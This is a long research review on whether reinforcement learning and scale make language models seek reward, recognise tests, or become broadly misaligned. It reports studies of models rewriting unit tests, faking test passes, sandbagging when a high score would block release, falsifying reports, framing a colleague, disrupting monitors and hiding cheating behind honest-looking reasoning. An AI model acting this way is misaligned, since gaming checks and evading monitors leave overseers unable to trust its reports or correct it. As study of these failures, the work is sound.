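To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well of the three.

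They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to rewrite the unit tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 33 points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Both results are for list comprehensions on short Python tasks. Since the synthetic documents never mentioned rewriting tests, the increase suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to rewrite them. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

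### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3 from the reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of belief. They tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown as well.

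Coding style matters little in itself, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

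| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column shows the odds of a broken promise under the first belief divided by the odds under the second. Beliefs about the grader had a modest effect on the early checkpoint and a very large effect on the late checkpoint.

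The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The rate stayed near that level when the model believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty and the grader did not. It fell to 9% only when the model believed that the grader, not the leaders, wanted honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second task, where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports.

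These results come from one training run, and the comparison of honesty covers only two checkpoints. The trend in coding style was clear on short Python tasks and on the task with the promise, but weak or mixed on longer programming exercises and ethical dilemmas. Models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs in more complex settings, so a small gap there is hard to interpret. The extra training may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the experiment does not measure how far the o3 that OpenAI released would have followed its grader.

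In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* described a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents or training settings were unsuitable, since they had to adjust both extensively. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may also have done less than o3's to teach the model to follow the grader, since Olmo 3 had the smallest rise in reward hacking of the four models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared before and after reasoning training.

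### Why greater capability could strengthen the tendency

Reward-seeking raises a model's score only if the model predicts its grader well. In the example with 100 coding problems, suppose that the reward-seeking model misjudges what the tests accept on a share $e$ of the problems and fails those. It then passes a share $1-e$, compared with 95% for the model that writes what users want, so it scores higher only if $e$ is below 5%, the share of problems with faulty tests. A weak model that tried to predict its grader would probably score lower than one that just did the work, while a stronger model could score higher. Better tests weaken the incentive to seek reward. If the developers repaired four of the five faulty tests, the reward-seeking model would have to misjudge fewer than 1% of the problems to score higher, which would be easier for a more capable model.

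More varied training might have a similar effect to greater capability. The post *Physics of RL* gives a mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out rarer than competing motivations and still dominate after training, if the training is diverse enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

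A simpler calculation gives the same kind of boundary. In the policy gradient methods that Shang and colleagues analysed, a behaviour with above-average reward grows at first in proportion to how common it already is. Suppose training covers $N$ kinds of task equally. For each kind, the model has a habit that works only on that kind and starts at a frequency of 10%. Reward-seeking works on every kind but starts at 0.1%. If both earn the same reward, each habit grows at a rate proportional to 10%/$N$, because only one task in $N$ reinforces it, while reward-seeking grows at a rate proportional to 0.1%. Reward-seeking therefore grows faster if there are more than 100 kinds of task. If it started at 0.01%, there would have to be more than 1,000.

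The calculation also shows that variety in tasks is not enough to favor reward-seeking over good intentions. Variety gives general rules an advantage over narrow tricks, but doing what developers intend is also a general rule, and in a model trained on human instructions it probably starts out much more common than reward-seeking. For reward-seeking to overtake it, there must also be tasks on which the grader rewards something other than what developers intend, or some reason why reward-seeking is easier to learn.

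Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes that a model may learn to seek reward because reward-seeking is a simple goal. A model that wants reward can aim for it without first working out how reward would serve some other goal. The essay argues that related goals are plausible for the same reason. But doing what the user asks is also a simple goal, at least when the request is clear, so we can't tell from simplicity alone which goal a model will learn.

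The evidence so far concerns additional reinforcement learning, not model size. All the o3 checkpoints came from the same run, and the later ones had received more training. Nobody has published a comparison of the grader gap in small and large models given the same reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because companies are expanding reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation. That forecast is reasonable if the quality of grading stays the same, but developers are also changing their graders, and the most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less on common tests than many of their predecessors.

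### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being graded, a good test score gives little information about how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20%, or 16.2%. If a later version recognises four fifths of them, the measured rate falls to 4.8%, even though the model still misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, which shows that an effect of this size is possible.

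Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, measured how often o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test at different points in the same training. It did so in 2% of its attempts at alignment tests early on and 20.6% by the end, although the training included no such tests. The model never wrote this on tests of ability.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story in the prompt. Reasoning about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut counts as metagaming, even when the model does not conclude that it is in an evaluation. Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and ability. In the task about falsifying reports, it became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain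 the increase. The model also began to use odd terms for whoever might be judging it, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which a search for words like "test" or "grader" would miss.

Recognising oversight did not make o3 behave better during this period. In many of the alignment tests, misconduct increased or remained about as common. A model that thinks it is being graded still has to guess what the grader wants, and o3 may often have guessed that the grader wanted the task finished. Recognising a test can therefore make a model's score misleadingly high or low.

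Safety and alignment training affected metagaming and misconduct differently across tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint of this run with the o3 that OpenAI released. On an impossible coding task, where the model may falsely claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct, which here meant giving deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

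Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large improvement on falsified reports came from the model learning to be honest for good reasons or from the model no longer writing down its thoughts about oversight. Such unwritten reasoning does occur. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping the model to earn reward.

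Explicit metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in roughly 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations inside OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Their counts exclude reasoning that the models didn't write down.

### Does learned cheating spread?

Training a model to cheat on coding problems might teach it to follow the grader, as Redwood's two models suggest, but it might also teach it to misbehave when no grader would reward that. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about some ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also behaved badly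 on unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models and tools. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion. The training tasks were programming-contest problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve in one try. As in the Anthropic study, a model could cheat by writing a program that made every comparison come out as "equal", stopped with a signal of success before the tests ran, or changed the test report to show a pass.

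When the prompt described these exploits and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. When the models knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to use them but the gpt-oss models did not. The table shows the rates of misconduct for the Olmo models trained on documents, with two runs for each size.

| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions | Questions about alignment |
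|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Most of the misconduct occurred in a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague. To find out how much of the misconduct came from learning to cheat, Golechha and colleagues put the same models through the same training with the exploits disabled. Across all tests, the 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat misbehaved significantly more than the one trained without exploits. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because the version trained without exploits also misbehaved somewhat more than it had before training.

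Model size had no consistent effect. The smaller Olmo model misbehaved more after training on documents, but the larger one misbehaved more in the runs with prompts. Learning to cheat in the runs with prompts barely increased misbehavior in gpt-oss-120b. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined documents with prompts, the same model learned to cheat and misbehaved less than before.

Some of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from how misconduct was measured. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judge had marked confused or garbled answers from open models as misconduct. They replaced it with a stricter judge that required clear evidence of harmful intent, and dropped two of the six original tests as unsuited to these models. Stricter judging would lower the rates, but would not explain why misconduct was common on one test and rare on others.

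Golechha and colleagues also suspect that their three exploits were so easy to memorise that the models learned individual tricks instead of a general habit of cheating. The Anthropic study used the same three, so the number of exploits alone cannot explain the difference, although Anthropic's production tasks may have been more varied. The difference may also come from the models themselves. Claude may associate cheating with wrongdoing more strongly than the open models do, and may have a firmer idea of itself. A model that has learned to cheat might then conclude that it is a bad model and act accordingly. None of the experiments has tested this explanation directly.

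The synthetic documents may themselves cause some of the misconduct. They increased misconduct in Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the Anthropic study. A LessWrong post from June 2026, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports no severe misconduct after training with reinforcement learning alone. Models that discover exploits without documents that present them as cheating may be less likely to connect those exploits with bad conduct in general.

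Golechha and colleagues also noticed that some models trained with a KL penalty described an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat. Models trained without the penalty wrote about the cheat openly, and misconduct on other tests was more common among them. This is consistent with the idea that cheating leads to other misconduct only if the model classifies its own behaviour as cheating. The evidence is preliminary because the comparison covers few runs, and misconduct may be harder to detect in a model whose written reasoning is misleading.

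Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no broad misconduct in the late o3 checkpoint on the two Anthropic tests they ran. This is weaker evidence against the Anthropic result than it seems, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout that part of o3's training, unlike in the training of Anthropic's models. The checkpoint still came to reason more about its grader, which suggests that reward-seeking can grow even when few exploits succeed.

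### Which pressures make a trait more common?

All these experiments compare a model before and after training, and a trait can become more common during training for several reasons. Thinking about the grader may earn the model more reward, or it may only accompany something else that does.

In an invented example, half of a model's attempts at a set of problems are long and half are short. Long attempts pass 70% of the time and short ones 40%. The model mentions its grader in 16% of the long attempts and 4% of the short ones, but for attempts of the same length, mentioning the grader doesn't affect the pass rate.

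| Attempts | Share of all attempts | Mention the grader | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50% | 16% | 70% |
| Short | 50% | 4% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 55% |

Attempts that mention the grader pass more often than the rest (64% versus 54%) only because a larger share of them are long. If training made the model imitate only its successful attempts, the share of attempts that mention the grader would rise from 10% to 11.6% after one round. Over many rounds it would approach 16%, because long attempts would replace short ones. The model would be learning to work for longer, but someone who saw only the rising rate might conclude that it was learning to please its grader.

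In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is. Apollo's researchers developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They want to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads with measurements that people who disagree can check.

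The right remedy depends on why mentions of the grader become more frequent. If faulty tests reward them, better tests should help. If they increase only because long attempts succeed more often, as in the example, fixing the tests would not change the trend, and penalising the mentions might teach the model to leave them out of its written reasoning.

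## How much of the gap comes from the base model?

Many of the unwanted behaviours, such as repeating popular misconceptions and acting like fictional villains, come from the base model, but later training has a large effect on how often they appear. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from each. Larger base models are better at imitating bad examples, but they probably also contain better concepts of honesty that later training can build on.

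### Predicting text and telling the truth

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people actually wrote. Suppose that 70% of the web pages about cracking one's knuckles claim that it causes arthritis, which is a myth, and that 30% deny it. If a model repeats the myth with probability $q$, its average loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces, is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

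| Probability of repeating the myth | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |

The loss is lowest at 70%, so a perfect predictor repeats the myth exactly as often as the web pages do. A model that nearly always told the truth would be a much worse predictor. A good predictor also uses context, so it would give the true answer more often when continuing a medical textbook and write a more convincing poisoner when continuing a thriller.

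In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether larger models repeat more human falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model remarked on glass and reflection, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time.

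| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Truthfulness fell steadily as models got larger, partly because small models often gave empty answers, which counted as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size. Empty answers don't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where no model could give one.

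The choice of questions may have exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then recovered slightly to 0.28 for the largest. Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that they had not used to choose the questions. When they changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the difficulty came from the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

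On the multiple-choice version, scores rose again at the largest sizes for some later models, including InstructGPT, DeepMind's Gopher and a model from Anthropic. Only InstructGPT had been trained on human feedback. Gopher's developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for quality. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt that encourages helpful, honest and harmless answers, and without that step its scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had. Anthropic's comparison is the most informative because it shows that a change after pretraining can reverse the effect of size.

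The recovery was slow at first. By simple extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters would have scored only 48%, compared with 95% for people. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress and warned that three sizes per model were too few for firm conclusions.

### Does feedback only change how often behaviours appear?

A common view is that a base model can already do everything an assistant does, and that feedback only makes some of those behaviors more frequent. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty seems to support this, because it multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly defines the most any alignment method can achieve with a fixed reward and base model.

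However, language models give almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so the formula by itself rules out very little. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, scores one point more than all the others and $\beta$ is 0.05, the best policy produces it about a third of the time. The practical limit comes from sampling. A training run that draws a million answers would almost certainly not produce this one, and so could not reinforce it.

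Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the original model never solves, however many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results in mathematics, including work by Yue and colleagues from 2025, in which the original model caught up with the trained one when both had enough attempts. In those experiments, reinforcement learning made models more reliable but did not enlarge the set of problems they could solve.

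Zhai and colleagues suspected that tasks with several dependent steps might be different. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must search for the director and then use the name in a second search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 200 search problems, half of which had dependent steps. They then gave both the original and the trained model 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems.

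| Problems (100 of each) | Solved by original | Solved by trained model | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, not in the training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what agents can do, but these numbers are weak evidence for that. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the original model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The starting model had also had instruction training, so the experiment does not compare a true base model with a trained one.

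Two ways of training on the same 200 problems differed more clearly. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine dependent-search problems that a model trained to imitate expert solutions did not, and failed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. The kind of training can therefore matter even when the starting model and the problems are the same.

The two views are easier to reconcile for long tasks. If the original model gets each step of a ten-step task right 20% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in ten million attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the long task 35% of the time. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but it would almost never have produced the finished work. An elaborate exploit, such as the fake C compiler that Codex produced in the SpecBench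 study, could arise in the same way from ordinary programming skills.

Even when feedback only changes how often a model shows a behaviour, that change can account for most of a deviation. Further training made fabricated citations much more common in Naboulsi's experiment, and it made models respond more to a user's stated preference in Parikh's. Both behaviours existed in the base models, but it would be misleading to say the base models caused most of the deviation.

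### Do models revert to their pretraining?

If feedback mostly changes how often a model gives each kind of response, further training might easily reverse the change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this happens, and that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a text probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a text with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. Better prediction therefore means shorter codes. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it gains most overall by compressing its largest body of data well. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller third dataset that disturbs the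 other two. They prove that, as the third dataset grows, compression of the other two worsens at rates inversely related to their sizes. Up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\text{loss of compression on alignment data}}{\text{loss of compression on pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

If a model were trained on 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 30 million tokens of alignment data, further fine-tuning would degrade its fit to the alignment data roughly 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

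The proof makes assumptions that real training does not meet. It assumes the model learns from all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and the latest stage usually has a strong influence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation. The proof is also about how well a model compresses a dataset, which is only indirectly related to how the model behaves.

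In the first of two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers, and compared the losses. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. The loss could also have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were more predictable text.

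In the second test, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The scores dropped steeply at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as a quick return to the pretrained state followed by resistance to leaving it.

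They then repeated this test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards in larger models and those with more pretraining.

This is weak evidence for a claim about frontier models. Three model sizes up to 7 billion parameters cannot establish a trend for models many times larger, and the pretraining comparison covers only a 50% increase within one run. The main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while developers now devote a growing share of compute to reinforcement learning. Larger models may also learn faster from whatever examples they get, which would produce the same steep fall without any tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. A test using bad examples unlike anything in the pretraining text could distinguish these explanations.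 Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the effect intensifies with size.

The experiments show that a small amount of further training can undo safety training in small open models. That matters to anyone who releases a model's parameters, but it does not explain why a model that nobody has retrained flatters a user or cheats on a test.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

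A model can also return to an unwanted behaviour without any retraining. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a general result about behaviours that training makes rare but does not remove. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text. They assume that the sources differ enough for a passage to indicate which one it came from, and that the bad source behaves badly whatever the prompt.

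Under these assumptions, if the bad source keeps any share of the mixture, some prompt can make the whole model behave almost as badly as that source. Rarer behaviours need longer prompts, but the length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the prompt length guaranteed to be enough, however rare the behaviour already was.

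Model size does not appear in the theorem, so scaling helps only if it removes the behaviour or makes it rarer or harder to distinguish. Wolf and colleagues conjecture, from preliminary evidence, that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct from good behaviour, and the second effect would partly cancel the first. They compared 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. Since nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, they used models fine-tuned to behave badly as substitutes.

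The theorem is about deliberate attacks. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but ordinary users may never write one, and it does not cover separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It is therefore more useful for explaining why safety training cannot guarantee good behaviour than for estimating how large the gap is in daily use.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

An experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in February 2025, and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), offers evidence about what base models contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without a warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained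 about a husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

The intention implied by the examples seems to matter more than the flawed code itself. The model did not become broadly misaligned when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, or when it was trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by training on number sequences written by a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned". The effect was strongest when the test questions had a similar format to the training data.

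More capable models were more susceptible, with a rate close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters by having them complete 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The difference in alignment grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. When they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation was 0.90.

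Only two of the 12 open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the effect from insecure code in both training runs. They were the only open models above 200 billion parameters that had already been instruction-trained, so the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that GPT-4o's rate in the original study was only 6% on the 48 preregistered questions.

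Betley and colleagues tested whether feedback training was necessary by fine-tuning a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. The base model gave misaligned answers even more often than the version trained to follow instructions, although misaligned answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code in this format. By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein found a larger average effect in the finished DeepSeek-V3.1 model (3.7 points on a ten-point scale) than in its base model (1.8). The potential for broad misconduct therefore exists before any training on feedback, but later training can apparently strengthen or weaken it.

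Broad misalignment is also often avoidable. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused it in open models, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This contradicts Betley and colleagues, who had concluded from one 32-billion-parameter model that early stopping would not work. With medical advice, however, broad misalignment appeared too early for early stopping to prevent it. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples is also unlike ordinary training. The evidence that cheating learned from rewards spreads to other misconduct is mixed.

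### Characters learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning on insecure code has led a model to recommend a hitman, plausibly because pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character and the fine-tuning examples fit a malicious one. It may be easier for training to strengthen that character everywhere than to teach a separate habit that applies only to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. One, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined.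 Increasing this feature's activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The same broad misconduct appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suggest that training may draw on a concept the model already has. In related work, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, even at the base-model stage, could help predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

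*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such features come from in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency.

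However, fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned. Training on the same content did change their behaviour when a language model had rewritten it as instructions and responses. Web stories may therefore teach a model what a villain is like without making the model act as one. Examples of an assistant behaving badly appear to have a much stronger effect, although the rewritten text might also have worked because a model wrote it. The web documents came from an open collection used as a substitute for the models' own pretraining data, which their developers have not published.

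### Better concepts of honesty

The same evidence supports a more hopeful view of large base models. A model that has learned to portray a liar must also have learned a good deal about honesty, and a larger model should represent both lying and honesty more accurately. Feedback could then produce good conduct from relatively few examples, because they would only have to indicate which character the developers want the model to portray.

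Several findings fit this view. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakens features linked to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, and that strengthening such features can restore good behaviour. In FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors, larger models represented honest and deceptive answers more distinctly. Strong models also learn well from weaker supervisors, which suggests that large models often contain information about the intended behaviour before they are trained on it.

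A model can have a useful concept of honesty and still behave dishonestly. If the feedback rewards flattery, a model that understands people better may flatter them more skilfully. Scale probably improves both helpful and harmful concepts, so the quality of later training matters more as base models grow.

A more direct test of the base model's contribution would compare two models of the same size, trained with the same feedback, that differ only in their pretraining data. Ji and colleagues recommend cleaning pretraining data but consider it expensive. Vetter and colleagues cite several 2026 projects that change the training data. Tice and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues filter pretraining data to improve later alignment, while Li and colleagues add selected alignment material during a middle stage of training.

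In Vetter's own results, training on stories about villains had little effect by itself, which suggests that removing them may not help much. But those models had already formed their concepts of good and bad characters before the experiment began, so the results are not conclusive. A model never trained on such stories might develop differently, or it might learn less about the conduct it should avoid.

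## What has narrowed the gap, and how much of that was scale?

The best-documented reductions in the gap came from changing the training data while model size stayed the same. Larger models probably learn more from such data, but no published estimate separates the effects of data and size in released models. In one experiment, a type of training that tended to reduce reward hacking in smaller models increased it in larger ones.

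### The case for scale

Two Anthropic papers from before ChatGPT gave reason for optimism about scale. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues found that simple interventions, such as a prompt that shows an assistant behaving well, helped larger models more. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF reduced the general ability of small models but preserved or slightly improved that of large ones. If so, developers of large models would not have to choose between ability and good behaviour.

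Developers can never write down everything they want, so a model has to infer the rest. A model asked to make a test suite run faster, for example, has to work out for itself that deleting the slow tests would defeat the purpose. The strongest version of the argument for scale is that a larger model knows more about what people usually mean, so it should misread fewer instructions and need fewer examples. It can also grade other models' work and write better tests, which improves the feedback for the next model.

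Several results described earlier support parts of this argument. Strong models often outperform the weak supervisors whose labels they learn from, and labelling guided by a detector left less deception in larger models. But a model that understands why the slow tests matter may still delete them if its training rewarded only speed.

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI are fairly positive about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple also finds current models more aligned than he expected. Both were judging finished models, so we can't tell from their views whether size or later training made the models better aligned.

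Newer evidence suggests that capable models can help find the remedies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and tried to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

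That is a benefit of capability, though it reaches the trained model indirectly, through better training. Like the automated researchers in the weak-to-strong project, these agents needed a trustworthy score to improve. A factor of 4.7 is also small compared with the size gap between the open models in most experiments and the largest commercial ones.

### Equal compute, different training data

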